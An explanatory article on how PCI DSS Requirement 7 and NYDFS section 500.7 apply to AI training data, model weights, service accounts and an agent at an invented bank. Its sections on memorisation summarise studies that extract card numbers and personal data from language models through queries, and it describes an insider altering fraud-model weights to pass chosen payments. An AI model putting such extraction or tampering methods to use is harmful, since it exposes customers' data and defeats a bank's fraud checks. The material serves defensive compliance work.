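# Access control for AI models and training data under PCI DSS Requirement 7 and NYDFS section 500.7

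## What do PCI DSS Requirement 7 and NYDFS section 500.7 require?

Access control determines which people and programs may do what to which data and systems. A bank that issues payment cards in New York must follow at least two sets of access control rules. The card industry imposes Requirement 7 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) through its contracts. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which supervises banks and insurers in the state, imposes section 500.7 of its cybersecurity regulation. Both require firms to give people only the access their work needs, review that access periodically, and withdraw it when the need ends.

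Both rules were written with employees, user accounts and databases in mind. Banks have since begun to train AI models on customer data and connect them to payment systems, and some of these models now act through their own accounts. Both rules cover software that handles the data they protect, including AI systems. Their wording fits some parts of an AI system better than others, and how they apply depends largely on the meaning of ordinary words such as "user" and "job".

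### Subjects, resources and permissions

An access rule gives a subject (a person or program) permission to read, change, delete or run a resource (a file, database or service). For example, "A call-centre clerk may read customer addresses" is a complete rule.

A computer system applies such a rule in two steps. Authentication establishes who the subject is, for example through a password and a code from a phone. Authorisation then determines what that subject may do. The glossary of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) makes the same distinction, describing authorisation as what an individual or program can do after successful authentication. Either step can fail without the other. A clerk who logs in correctly may still have too much access, such as permission to download the whole customer file, and carefully chosen permissions don't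 stop a thief who has signed in as the clerk from using the clerk's access. Requirement 7 and section 500.7 mostly concern authorisation, while Requirement 8 and section 500.12 cover authentication. Mayer Brown (2026) report that since 1 November 2025 the New York regulation has required multi-factor authentication, meaning at least two different kinds of proof of identity, for all user access to all information systems.

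Two principles guide what a firm should authorise. Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task requires, and need to know means giving access only to the data a task requires. A firm can follow one and break the other. A clerk who opens one customer's record at a time but can also delete it has too much privilege. A clerk with read-only access to every customer's record has modest privileges but can see far too much data.

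Most banks with thousands of employees use role-based access control (RBAC) because they cannot write a rule for each person. The bank attaches permissions to roles such as "clerk" or "fraud analyst" and then assigns people to those roles. Attribute-based access control instead determines permissions from facts about the person, the resource and the situation, such as department or time of day. The Council's guidance mentions both as acceptable models.

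A service account is an account that a program uses. PCI DSS calls these "application and system accounts", and the Council notes that they usually have elevated privileges and that individuals do not typically use them. A privileged account allows security-relevant functions that ordinary users cannot perform, such as creating other accounts or changing how a server works. A service account can also be privileged, like the one used by a program that installs new software on the bank's servers at night.

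### The parts of an AI system

An AI model learns from records called training data. Anyone who can read these records can see any customer information they contain, and editing them can change what the model learns. The training pipeline is the storage, code, jobs and registries that turn the data into a trained model. Its jobs usually run under service accounts that read training data in bulk, and anyone who can edit its code can alter the model without changing any training data.

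The pipeline produces a file of model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with that file and compatible software can run the model on another machine, where the bank's logins don't control access. Most people in the bank never need the file. They use the model through an inference endpoint, a network interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs, such as a score or an answer, without showing the caller the weights or the training data.

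An AI agent is a model with tools and accounts that let it act on its output, such as by making a payment or changing a record. It is a resource because people and programs send it instructions, and it is also a subject because it opens files and calls services under an account. A bank needs access rules for it in both roles.

Neither the PCI DSS glossary nor the New York regulation defines any of these parts, but broader terms cover most of them. The Council counts software, servers, cloud components, code repositories and deployment tools as PCI DSS "system components" if they belong to the card data environment, connect to it or could affect the security of card data. NYDFS defines an information system as a discrete set of electronic resources organised for collecting, processing, using or sharing information, among other purposes. A training pipeline that runs on customer records meets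 that definition, whether or not the trained model is itself protected data, which is a harder question.

### An invented bank

Larkfield Bank, an invented example, holds a New York banking charter and issues debit and credit cards. It employs 2,600 people, has annual revenue of $700 million and runs three AI systems.

The bank's fraud-scoring model scores every card payment for how likely it is to be fraudulent. Data scientists trained it on two years of tokenised transactions, in which the bank has replaced each card number with a substitute value and keeps the key to the substitution elsewhere. When a customer pays, the payment system calls the model's endpoint under a service account to get the score before approving the payment.

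The support assistant is a language model that the bank fine-tuned, or trained further, on call-centre transcripts. Clerks type in a customer's problem and get a suggested answer. The transcripts contain names, addresses, account details and, occasionally, a full card number that a caller read out.

The third system is an agent that handles refunds. It reads a customer's complaint, looks up the payment and compares the case with the bank's policy. For amounts up to $200, it instructs the payment system to return the money. Staff handle larger refunds. The agent works under its own service account, and nobody at the bank approves the small refunds individually.

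### Requirement 7 of PCI DSS

The seventh of PCI DSS's twelve principal requirements restricts access "by business need to know". The Council intends the standard for every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data or could affect its security. That includes merchants, payment processors, the banks that serve merchants (acquirers) and the banks that issue cards. The Council writes the standard, but payment brands and acquirers decide who must comply with it through their own compliance programmes. Where PCI DSS conflicts with a country's or state's law, the law applies.

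PCI DSS centres on the primary account number, the long number on the card. Cardholder data means at least that full number, plus the name, expiry date and service code when they appear with it. The standard also protects sensitive authentication data, such as PINs and the short verification code. The cardholder data environment (CDE) consists of the systems, people and processes that handle this data, and any systems with unrestricted connectivity to them.

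PCI DSS version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, is in force. It is a limited revision of version 4.0, published in March 2022, and neither added nor deleted requirements, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. The Council's *Request for Comments* invited feedback on v4.0.1 from 3 June to 20 July 2026 as the start of the next iteration, and asked in particular how the standard could support AI innovation. The Council's *Press Releases* list new guidance on securing AI in payment environments, dated 7 October 2026, but no new version of the standard.

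Each clause comes with a test for assessors and an objective. A firm can do what the clause prescribes, which the Council calls the "defined approach", or meet the objective by other means under the "customized approach", which is meant for firms with mature risk management. The objectives sometimes cover more than the clauses they accompany.

Clause 7.1.1 requires the firm to document its access policies and procedures, keep them up to date, use them and make them known to the people they affect. Clause 7.1.2 requires it to assign responsibility for every activity in Requirement 7.

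Under 7.2.1, the first substantive requirement, the firm must define an access control model. According to the Council's guidance, a model lists the resources to protect, the job functions that need them and the activities each function performs on each resource. Larkfield would start by listing its card database, its transcript store, the store of tokenised transactions and the fraud model's endpoint. It would then list the job functions and record what each may do with each resource, with a blank entry meaning no access. A clerk reads one customer's record at a time. A data scientist reads the tokenised transactions but has no access to the card database, while the database administrator maintains the card database but has no access to the transcripts. The guidance also recommends separation of duties, so that, for instance, the people who administer access do not also administer the audit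 functions that would reveal its misuse.

Once the access control model exists, the bank assigns access to each user, including privileged users, under 7.2.2. Access must match the user's job classification and function, with the least privileges the job needs. For example, the Council says a database administrator or backup administrator should not get the same privileges as the overall systems administrator. It also suggests privileged access management, which grants privileged access only while someone needs it and revokes it immediately afterwards. Under 7.2.3, authorised personnel must approve the privileges, and the approval must be documented. Assessors compare user IDs and their privileges with the documented approvals, so a permission added without a documented approval will fail the test, even if it was sensible.

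Requirement 7.2.4 exists because people change jobs and keep their old permissions. At least once every six months, the firm must review all user accounts and their privileges, correct any inappropriate access and have management acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. The Council defines "every six months" as at least once every 180 to 184 days, or on the same day of each sixth month. The review covers vendors' accounts and staff accounts on third-party cloud services, so at Larkfield it would include a data scientist's login to a rented training platform if that platform is in scope. If a review is late, the firm can still be compliant if it has followed a documented process for noticing the lapse, finding the cause and catching up.

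Requirement 7.2.5 covers the accounts that programs use. The firm must assign and manage application and system accounts on the basis of "the least privileges necessary for the operability of the system or application", and limit their access to the systems, applications or processes that specifically require their use. Access therefore depends on what the program needs to run rather than on a person's job. The Council reasons that an intruder who takes over such an account gets all the access the program had. As a baseline, its guidance suggests keeping the account out of administrator groups, restricting the computers and hours of use, and removing remote access. For the account Larkfield's payment system uses to call the fraud model, this might mean a single permission to call the endpoint, from the payment servers only.

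Clause 7.2.5.1 also requires the firm to review service accounts, but it sets no interval. The firm chooses one in a targeted risk analysis, which is a written analysis of the risk relevant to a single requirement. Larkfield might review the refund agent's account every month and a reporting program's account once a year, as long as it could justify the difference. In each review, the firm checks whether the access remains appropriate "for the function being performed", and management has to acknowledge the result, as with user accounts. Clauses 7.2.4, 7.2.5 and 7.2.5.1 were only best practice until 31 March 2025 and are now mandatory.

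Clause 7.2.6 deals only with query access to stores of card data. The Council says misuse of this access has "been a regular cause of data breaches". A query is a request in a database language, and a person who can write any query can ask for every card number at once. The clause therefore restricts users to applications or other programmatic methods, such as a stored procedure that takes one customer number and returns one record. Only the responsible administrators may query the store directly. A fraud analyst at Larkfield can run the searches that a screen permits but cannot write new ones.

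The text of 7.2.6 covers user access, and a note refers to 7.2.5, 7.2.5.1 and three clauses of Requirement 8 for application and system accounts. The objective of 7.2.6 is not limited to user access. It prohibits direct, unfiltered queries of card data by anyone except an authorised administrator. A language model can write database queries, so a bank could let one query card data directly under a service account. The text of 7.2.6 would not cover this access, but its objective would prohibit it. Under 7.2.5, the bank would still have to show that the program cannot work without such broad access, which would be hard for most purposes.

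The remaining clauses cover automated enforcement. Clause 7.3.1 requires an access control system that covers all system components and restricts access by need to know. Clause 7.3.2 requires the system to enforce the permissions the firm has assigned to "individuals, applications, and systems". The objective of 7.3.2 adds that individual accounts should inherit their rights only from group membership, which in practice means assigning rights by role, with no personal exceptions. Clause 7.3.3 sets the default to "deny all", so access is blocked until a rule grants it. The Council warns that some products allow all access by default.

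Requirement 7 covers employees, contractors, consultants, vendors and other third parties. It does not apply to cardholders, so a customer who checks a statement online is not a "user" under it. Requirement 8 sets the deadlines for removing access. The firm must immediately revoke access for people who leave (8.2.5) and remove or disable inactive user accounts within 90 days (8.2.6).

### Section 500.7 of the New York regulation

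Section 500.7 is part of 23 NYCRR 500, a New York regulation that took effect in 2017. Some lawyers write the number as 500.07, including the New York State Bar Association in its summary of the original text. In one sentence, the original section required firms to limit user access privileges to systems that hold protected information and to review those privileges periodically. The current wording comes from NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500*, which took effect on 1 November 2023 and gave firms 18 months, until May 2025, to comply with the new parts of section 500.7. The amended regulation's last provisions, on multi-factor authentication and asset inventories, took effect on 1 November 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules* (2025).

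Part 500 binds "covered entities", which are individuals and organisations that operate, or are required to operate, under a licence, charter or similar authorisation under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws. Small firms, such as those with fewer than 20 employees and independent contractors, are exempt from much of the regulation, including the sections on encryption, penetration testing and incident response. They still have to comply with section 500.7.

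The NYDFS regulation protects nonpublic information (NPI), a wider category than card data. NPI includes electronic information that combines an individual's name or other identifier with a social security number, driver's licence number, account or card number, security code or biometric record. It also includes health information, and business information whose disclosure or alteration would materially harm the firm.

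NYDFS's *Access privileges and management*, the codified text of section 500.7, requires a firm to base its access controls on its risk assessment, which is its own analysis of the cybersecurity risks it faces. Under paragraph (a)(1), the firm must limit user access privileges on systems that provide access to NPI "to only those necessary to perform the user's job". This rule includes both least privilege and need to know, although the paragraph uses neither term.

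Paragraphs (a)(2) and (a)(3) require the firm to limit how many privileged accounts exist, what each can do and when anyone uses them. An administrator at Larkfield should read email under an ordinary account and switch to the privileged one only for work that needs it. Under (a)(4), the firm must review all user access privileges at least annually and remove or disable accounts and access that are no longer necessary. Paragraph (a)(5) requires it to disable or securely configure protocols for the remote control of devices, and (a)(6) requires it to "promptly terminate access following departures". Part 500 does not define "promptly". Subdivision (b) requires firms that use passwords to have a written password policy that meets industry standards.

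NYDFS places further duties on larger firms, which it calls "Class A companies". To count as one, a covered entity must have grossed $20 million or more in both of its two most recent fiscal years. It must also have either averaged more than 2,000 employees over those years or grossed more than $1 billion in each of them. The $20 million includes affiliates' revenue from business in New York. The employee count and the $1 billion include affiliates anywhere, but only those that share information systems, cybersecurity resources or a cybersecurity programme with the firm. Larkfield qualifies because it has 2,600 employees, although its revenue is below $1 billion.

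A Class A company must monitor privileged access activity and install a privileged access management solution, which PCI DSS suggests but does not require. It must also automatically block commonly used passwords for all accounts on systems it owns or controls, and for all other accounts wherever feasible. If blocking is infeasible, its chief information security officer can approve an equivalent control in writing and must renew the approval at least annually.

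The superintendent of NYDFS enforces the regulation. A single failure to meet an obligation can be a violation, as can a material failure to comply with any section for a 24-hour period. Every April, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer sign either a certification that the firm materially complied in the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not.

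None of this mentions AI. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in 2023, in response to public comments on its draft amendment, NYDFS declined to add a separate section on AI and said it expects firms to account for AI-related risks in their risk assessments and cybersecurity programmes. In May 2026 the department issued two letters on the risks of the most advanced AI models, both of which state that they are not new rulemaking. The letters still carry some weight, since Sidley notes that NYDFS has cited earlier letters in settlements with firms.

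### The two rules side by side

| | PCI DSS Requirement 7 | Section 500.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Contract; payment brands and acquirers decide who must comply | State regulation; the NYDFS superintendent enforces it |
| Who is bound | Organisations that store, process or transmit card data or could affect its security | Holders of a New York banking, insurance or financial services licence or similar authorisation, and those who ought to hold one |
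| Data protected | Cardholder data and sensitive authentication data | Nonpublic information, including card numbers linked to a person |
| Limit on people's access | Job classification and function | The user's job |
| Review of people's access | Every six months | At least annually |
| Service accounts | Express rule: the least privileges the application needs to operate | No separate rule; included in the definition of a privileged account |
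| Review of service accounts | At an interval the firm sets by risk analysis | No separate interval |
| People who leave | Revoke access immediately (Requirement 8) | Terminate access promptly |
| Privileged access management tools | Suggested | Mandatory for Class A companies |

Both rules apply to much of Larkfield's data. A record that pairs a customer's name with a full card number is cardholder data under PCI DSS and NPI under Part 500, and the bank can satisfy both by following the stricter rule on each point. It reviews staff access to the card database every six months, which exceeds Part 500's annual minimum. Only Part 500 applies to transcripts that contain account numbers but no card numbers and are stored on systems well separated from the card data, so a yearly review is enough for them. Many banks would find it simpler to run one review of everything every six months.

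### Whose job does a program do?

The service accounts row matters most for AI systems. PCI DSS has a rule for programs and a standard for applying it, while the only standard in paragraph (a)(1) of section 500.7 is "the user's job".

Part 500 does cover some service accounts. NYDFS defines a privileged account as any "authorized user account or service account" that can perform security-relevant functions ordinary users may not perform, such as adding, changing or removing other accounts or changing the configuration of systems. If a program in Larkfield's training pipeline can reconfigure servers, its account is privileged and the bank must limit what it can do. But the limit is again what is necessary "to perform the user's job", and a program has no job in the usual sense. The bank could read "job" as the program's function, which leads to the same result as PCI DSS, or as the job of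 the employee responsible for the program. The second reading is looser, since a data scientist's work may require a great deal of access that one nightly script does not need.

An ordinary service account is harder to classify. The refund agent reads complaints, looks up payments and returns money, but it creates no accounts and changes no configurations. Issuing refunds looks more like a financial function than a security-relevant one, though the examples in the definition are not exhaustive and someone could argue otherwise. If the account is not privileged, only the rules on "user access privileges" could apply. Part 500 never defines "user" by itself, but it defines an "authorized user" as an employee, contractor, agent or other person who takes part in the firm's business and has authority to use its systems. "Agent" in that list means a human or a firm that acts for the bank, because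 the regulation defines a person as an individual or an entity such as a corporation. On a literal reading, then, a service account that can see every customer's records could fall outside (a)(1) if it has no administrative powers.

A bank would be unwise to rely on the literal reading of section 500.7, because other sections of Part 500 cover most of the gap in its drafting. Section 500.2 requires a cybersecurity programme that protects NPI from unauthorised access and use, whoever or whatever is responsible, and section 500.3 requires a written policy on access controls and identity management. Both are based on the risk assessment, which NYDFS expects to cover AI. When it sets a penalty, the department also considers how far a firm's policies are consistent with nationally recognised frameworks, such as those of NIST, the US standards agency.

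Larkfield's simplest option is to apply the PCI DSS criterion to all its service accounts, including those that never handle card numbers. It writes down what each program does and grants the access that function needs. For the account that calls the fraud model, this takes a line or two because the payment system always sends the same kind of request. The refund agent is harder because the records it needs depend on what a customer has written in a complaint.

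## When does a model or its training data fall under these rules?

A system can fall under Requirement 7 or section 500.7 because of data that it stores or that passes through it. Under PCI DSS, it can also come into scope because of the other systems it can reach. A bank can usually classify training data by looking at it, but a trained model is harder to classify because nobody can search its weights for card numbers.

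### The two scope tests

The PCI Security Standards Council applies its standard to the card data environment and to any other system that could affect the security of card data. The standard applies to card data stored in any format, including images and audio recordings, and its examples of systems that handle card data include fraud monitoring systems. A bank can take a system out of scope by isolating it, but only if an intruder who took it over still could not affect the security of card data. The bank must confirm its scope every year, and the Council expects documented evidence for any decision that a requirement does not apply to a system.

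Encryption alone rarely takes card data out of scope. Encrypted card numbers stay in scope if the decryption key is in the same environment, or if the organisation that can reach the numbers can also reach the key. A storage company that holds a bank's encrypted backups without the key can exclude them from its own scope, but the bank cannot.

Paragraph (a)(1) of section 500.7 covers "information systems that provide access to nonpublic information". NYDFS does not define "provide access". On an ordinary reading, a system provides access to nonpublic information if someone can obtain the information through it, wherever it is stored, so both a search page and the database behind it would count.

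Training data that contains protected records meets these tests like any other copy. If a data scientist copies a table of card numbers to a laptop to try out a model, the laptop comes into scope for PCI DSS. If the table contains customers' names and account numbers but no card numbers, the laptop provides access to NPI and section 500.7 applies.

NYDFS addressed data held for AI in a letter of 16 October 2024, *Cybersecurity Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence and Strategies to Combat Related Risks*. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *NYDFS Issues Industry Letter on Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the letter added no compliance requirements but explained how firms can use the existing regulation to manage AI risks. It advises firms to protect the large volumes of data they hold for AI from attackers, and reminds them to dispose of NPI they no longer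 need, including NPI used for AI. Eversheds Sutherland's *AI at the gate*, a law firm's summary of the letter, notes that firms increase their risk when they pool data to build their own AI. Pooling puts records that used to sit behind separate permissions in one place, where a single stolen login may expose them all.

### Card data in a training set

In September 2025 the PCI Security Standards Council published principles for using AI in payment environments. The only mandatory one is that firms deploy and manage AI systems in compliance with whichever of the Council's standards apply. Using AI doesn't remove or bypass any requirement, however hard it is to see how the system works. The other principles are guidance. For example, firms should remove sensitive information and secrets, including unsecured card data, login credentials and cryptographic keys, from training data before they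 use it. The Council recommends this because AI systems have revealed sensitive information in their output, sometimes in response to malicious prompts and sometimes with no direct prompting.

Requirement 3.5.1 of PCI DSS lists the acceptable ways to make stored card numbers unreadable, and some suit model training better than others. A model learns almost nothing from properly encrypted numbers, so the training pipeline would have to decrypt them first, which would bring it into scope. Truncation permanently removes part of the number, leaving, for example, only the last four digits. Those digits have only 10,000 possible values, so a fraud model could not determine from them whether nine purchases in an hour came from one card or several.

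Larkfield's fraud data uses tokens instead. The people who train the model can't recover the card numbers without the lookup that matches tokens to cards. If the bank always gives the same card the same token, the model can still follow the card's spending. It could also do this with a keyed hash, a scrambled version of the number computed with a secret key. But putting hashes and truncated numbers in the same training set is risky. The Council warns that someone with both versions of a number can reconstruct the original with "relatively trivial effort", and requires controls to prevent this.

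The rule for sensitive authentication data, such as PINs and card verification codes, is much stricter. Under Requirement 3.3.1, a firm may not store this data after a payment has been authorised, even if the data is encrypted and even if the firm holds no card numbers. Firms cannot use the customized approach to meet this requirement. Issuers may store the data if they can document a legitimate business need, which the Council defines as one necessary for an issuing function.

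Larkfield issues cards, so it can keep some of this data to check its customers' payments. But training a support assistant is hardly an issuing function, so if callers have read out their verification codes, the bank must remove the codes from the transcripts before training. The bank could more easily argue that the issuer exception covers a fraud model, but it rarely needs the exception there, because the model can learn from a record of whether the code matched rather than the code itself.

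### Do weights contain their training data?

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that, given a passage from the training data, it assigns a higher probability to the text that came next. If that text was a customer's phone number, the model may learn to give those exact digits the highest probability. Researchers call this memorisation, and they use "extraction" to mean recovering the memorised text from the model.

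Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, tested this on real secrets. They used emails from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had published during an investigation, and trained a separate small model on the emails of each employee who had sent a social security or card number. They then measured how highly each model ranked the real number among all possible numbers of the same format. Their score, called exposure, is

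exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the real value).

There are about 10¹⁶ possible card numbers, so a card number that the model ranks first has an exposure of about 53. The researchers recovered three of the ten secrets: two card numbers, with estimated exposures of 52 and 48, and a social security number. They could not recover another card number with an exposure of 36, although by the formula that score narrows the possibilities to roughly 150,000. The models were tiny by current standards, but the researchers had not planted these secrets.

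In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) examined OpenAI's GPT-2. They defined a string as extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation, among strings of the same length, of some preceding text. Of 1,800 candidate passages they generated, more than 600 were verbatim training text, and one attack revealed a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the recovered strings appeared in only one training document.

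Much larger models also memorise text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes recovering thousands of near-verbatim words of the first Harry Potter novel from each of four commercial models, and 97.5% of one book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But passages from a famous novel appear many times on the web, so this is weak evidence that a model would memorise the details of a customer who appears in two call transcripts.

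Experiments with fine-tuned models are closer to a bank's situation. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four models with roughly one to two billion parameters. Each value appeared 1 to 50 times. The simulated attacker knew the text before each value and could query the model, but could not see the weights or training data.

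The models output a much larger share of the values that appeared more often in their training data. Google's Gemma-2-2B output 46.9% of the values that appeared five times and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. For Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B, the rates were 16.4% and 64.4%. Gemma-3-1B output almost none of the values that appeared ten times but 61.7% of those that appeared fifty times. In a further test on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers varied how often the same 50 values appeared. They recovered none at one appearance and 90% at ten. The rates may be higher than a bank should expect, because part of the fine-tuning trained the models to find and repeat personal information.

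Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied a case with less obvious risk, in which personal data appeared in the documents the models read but not in the answers they learned to give. After fine-tuning on German hospital records, a one-billion-parameter Llama model correctly completed 91 names when the researchers supplied the preceding text and the first letter. The original model completed 25, presumably because some names are easy to guess. Each model's correct completions included only 15 different names. Without the first letter, each model completed one name.

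Repetition was also a poor predictor in this study, explaining less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers recovered a name. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and the data's usefulness to the task matter more. That could explain much of the difference from the results of Noor and colleagues, whose models learned to produce the sensitive values as output. Which result is more relevant to Larkfield depends on what its assistant learns to write. If it learns to imitate clerks, and clerks read account numbers back to callers, it is being trained to produce those numbers.

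A bank can reduce memorisation with differentially private training, which limits how far any single example can change the weights and adds random noise. Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts on models trained this way, though they caution that stronger attacks might succeed. The training also lowered accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma-2-2B and from 78.8% to 47.4% for LLaMA-3.2-1B.

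Removing sensitive data before training does not impair the training method in this way, but filters miss data with typing errors or unexpected formats. After training, a bank can check the result only by trying to extract data from the model. Noor and colleagues found that a common privacy score, which estimates whether a record was in the training data, was barely better than chance at predicting which values an attacker could recover.

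### Two answers from European privacy law

The Council's AI principles do not specify whether model weights that have memorised card numbers count as stored card data. European privacy regulators have faced a similar question because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies only to personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that storing a language model is not processing personal data. In its view, the weights record statistical relationships between fragments of words and contain no information about an identifiable person, even if the training data did. The model's inputs and outputs can still be personal data.

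The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different approach in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it directly, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, given the means they are reasonably likely to use.

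Neither answer binds a New York bank, but the reasoning still applies. The Hamburg argument is weak when a short prompt can recover a card number. An encrypted file doesn't contain readable digits either, yet PCI DSS keeps it in scope when the key is available. One could reply that a key always returns the true number, while a model also generates plausible false ones that an attacker may be unable to distinguish from it. The attacker also may not know the preceding text needed to recover the number. These are good reasons to think that some models reveal very little, but they don't show that weights can never contain protected data.

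The Board's approach fits the experiments better, because the likelihood of extraction varies widely with the model and the training data. It also suits the wording of section 500.7. If a clerk can get other customers' account numbers out of a model, the model in practice provides access to NPI. Under PCI DSS, the cautious course is to treat weights as stored card data if the training set contained readable card numbers, unless the bank has good evidence that nobody can recover them.

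If weights are treated as protected data, requirements beyond access control also apply. Section 500.15 requires a firm to encrypt stored NPI or, if encryption is infeasible, to use an alternative that its chief information security officer has approved. Section 500.13 requires firms to dispose of customer information they no longer need, except where "targeted disposal is not reasonably feasible" because of how they maintain the information. That exception could cover a phone number spread across a billion weights, which the bank can't delete individually, but it would not justify keeping the original transcripts.

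Encryption also protects only the stored file. Once the bank loads the weights and runs the model, its output could show a clerk a full card number. Requirement 3.4.1 lets most staff see only the first digits, which identify the issuing bank, and the last four.

### Larkfield's models

If Larkfield isolates the fraud model's training system from both the token lookup and the card data environment, it has a good case that the training system is outside PCI DSS. The weights cannot reveal card numbers that were never in the training data, and the model returns a score instead of text.

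The endpoint is different because the payment system calls it for every card payment. If those calls include the card number, the endpoint processes card data and Requirement 7 applies. Larkfield could replace the number with a token before each call, but the endpoint would still be connected to a system that handles card data. To keep the endpoint out of scope, the bank would have to show that someone who took it over could not reach that data through the connection. Because the payment system calls the endpoint all day, it would probably be easier to accept that it is in scope.

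The fraud model may fall under section 500.7 even if it has memorised none of its training data. NPI includes business information whose disclosure or alteration would materially harm the firm. This part of the definition doesn't mention models, but it fits a fraud model well. A thief with the weights could test stolen-card purchases on a private copy of the model until they received low fraud scores, and an insider who altered the weights could make the bank approve such purchases. If Larkfield concludes that the damage would be material, the weights are NPI, and section 500.7 covers the systems that provide access to them.

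The support assistant's transcripts are NPI because they combine names with account numbers. The occasional full card number also brings the transcript store into scope for PCI DSS. When card data arrives through a channel not intended for it, the Council lets firms either secure the channel and include it in the card data environment, or securely delete the data and take measures to stop more from arriving that way. Deleting the numbers before training is better for Larkfield because it can't easily remove them from the model's weights afterwards.

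If Larkfield trained the assistant without cleaning the transcripts, the bank should treat the weights as both card data and NPI until it has tested them or trained a clean replacement. A customer who disputed a payment over ten calls may have read out the same card number each time, and in the experiments by Noor and colleagues, ten repetitions were enough for some models to reveal most of the planted values. If the bank removed names, account numbers and card numbers before training, the weights are much less of a concern, although a filter will have missed some of them.

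The assistant as a whole stays within section 500.7 whatever its weights contain, because it handles NPI every day when clerks type in customers' names and account details. Memorisation matters most for copies of the weights outside the running system, such as a backup, a file on a data scientist's laptop or a copy sent to a vendor. *TRAP* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on sensitive records such as support tickets, warns that the weights carry the memorised values, so sending a vendor the weights instead of the transcripts may still expose customers' data.

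Suppose Larkfield downloads a language model that another company has published and does not train it further. Anyone can download the file, and it contains none of the bank's data, so when stored on an isolated machine it has no obvious connection to either rule. The model's training data may have included personal details from the web, and *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that later fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised in earlier training. But those details did not come from Larkfield's customers, and a bank has no practical way to search for them all.

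The rules can apply once Larkfield starts using the model. If staff use it to summarise letters that contain account numbers, the system around it provides access to NPI. If it runs on a server in the card data environment, PCI DSS applies because the model is software in that environment, even though its weights are identical to the public copy. Since anyone can get those weights, the bank has little reason to keep them secret, but it does have good reason to control who can replace them.

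### Models outside both rules

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, may hold weights that neither rule covers. Part 500 applies directly to the company only if it holds, or is required to hold, a New York financial licence or similar authorisation. PCI DSS may apply to the system that takes its customers' card payments, but the company can isolate that system from the one that stores its weights. If it does so and the training data contained no cardholder data, the weights are outside the standard, however valuable or dangerous they are.

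If Larkfield sends customer records to such a company's model, section 500.11 requires the bank to have a policy on the security of its outside providers, including guidelines on their access controls. That policy protects the records the bank sends, but it does not make the developer's weights the bank's NPI.

Other rules address these weights directly. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to report serious safety incidents and to publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased weights. The amended act places a new office to oversee these developers within NYDFS, which also enforces section 500.7.

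The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to protecting their models against theft and unauthorised access, whether or not the weights contain personal data.

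## Who should be able to read or change model weights?

Very few people need to read a model's weights, and even fewer need to change them, because programs do nearly all of this work. A training job writes the weights file, and an inference service loads it. The most detailed proposals for controlling this access come from security researchers and frontier developers, who worry mainly that criminals or foreign governments will steal the most capable models. A bank can adopt many of their measures, but one of the best-known measures works only for very large models.

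### How weights differ from a database

Anyone with permission to read a model's weight file can take the entire model at once. Access can't be limited to one piece at a time, because a single weight is meaningless by itself and the inference service has to load the whole file before it can produce a score. By contrast, a clerk using Larkfield's customer database sees one record at a time. A thief who takes over the clerk's account has to make thousands of requests to copy the database, and the bank can log and limit each one.

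A stolen copy also keeps its value. A bank can cancel stolen card numbers, but it cannot cancel a model that runs on someone else's computer. The research organisation RAND (2024) reports that a leading model has leaked irreversibly at least once, and perhaps twice. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense. Running the model takes only some computing power and knowledge of the model's structure, which the weights may reveal.

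Every server that runs the model must load the weights file, so the bank can't lock the file away. If six servers run the fraud model, the bank has six working copies, plus backups, older versions and any copies data scientists have made for experiments, and a thief needs only the least protected one.

Weights are easier to protect than customer records in one respect. Clerks must read records to do their jobs, but a weights file is just a long list of numbers, and most people who work with a model only need to run or measure it. RAND points out that software can let them do so without giving them the file.

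### Theft and tampering

Someone who can read the weights can steal them. An insider with write access could tamper with them, for example by replacing the fraud model with a version that gives low scores to payments at one shop and otherwise behaves normally. The bank's usual accuracy tests might miss the change. RAND's recommendations cover only theft and copying, so a bank that follows them must still decide who may change the weights.

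The table below shows what the list of roles and permissions under clause 7.2.1 of PCI DSS might look like for the weights of Larkfield's fraud model. The registry stores every version of the model and records which one is live.

| Role | Reading the weights | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | No direct access; runs experiments through approved tools | None; submits code for a training job |
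| Training job | Only the version it starts from | Adds new versions; cannot alter or delete old ones |
| Inference service | Only the approved version | None |
| Registry administrator | None; manages permissions and records | Makes a version live after someone else approves it; cannot upload one |
| Cloud provider | Stores encrypted files without the keys | None |

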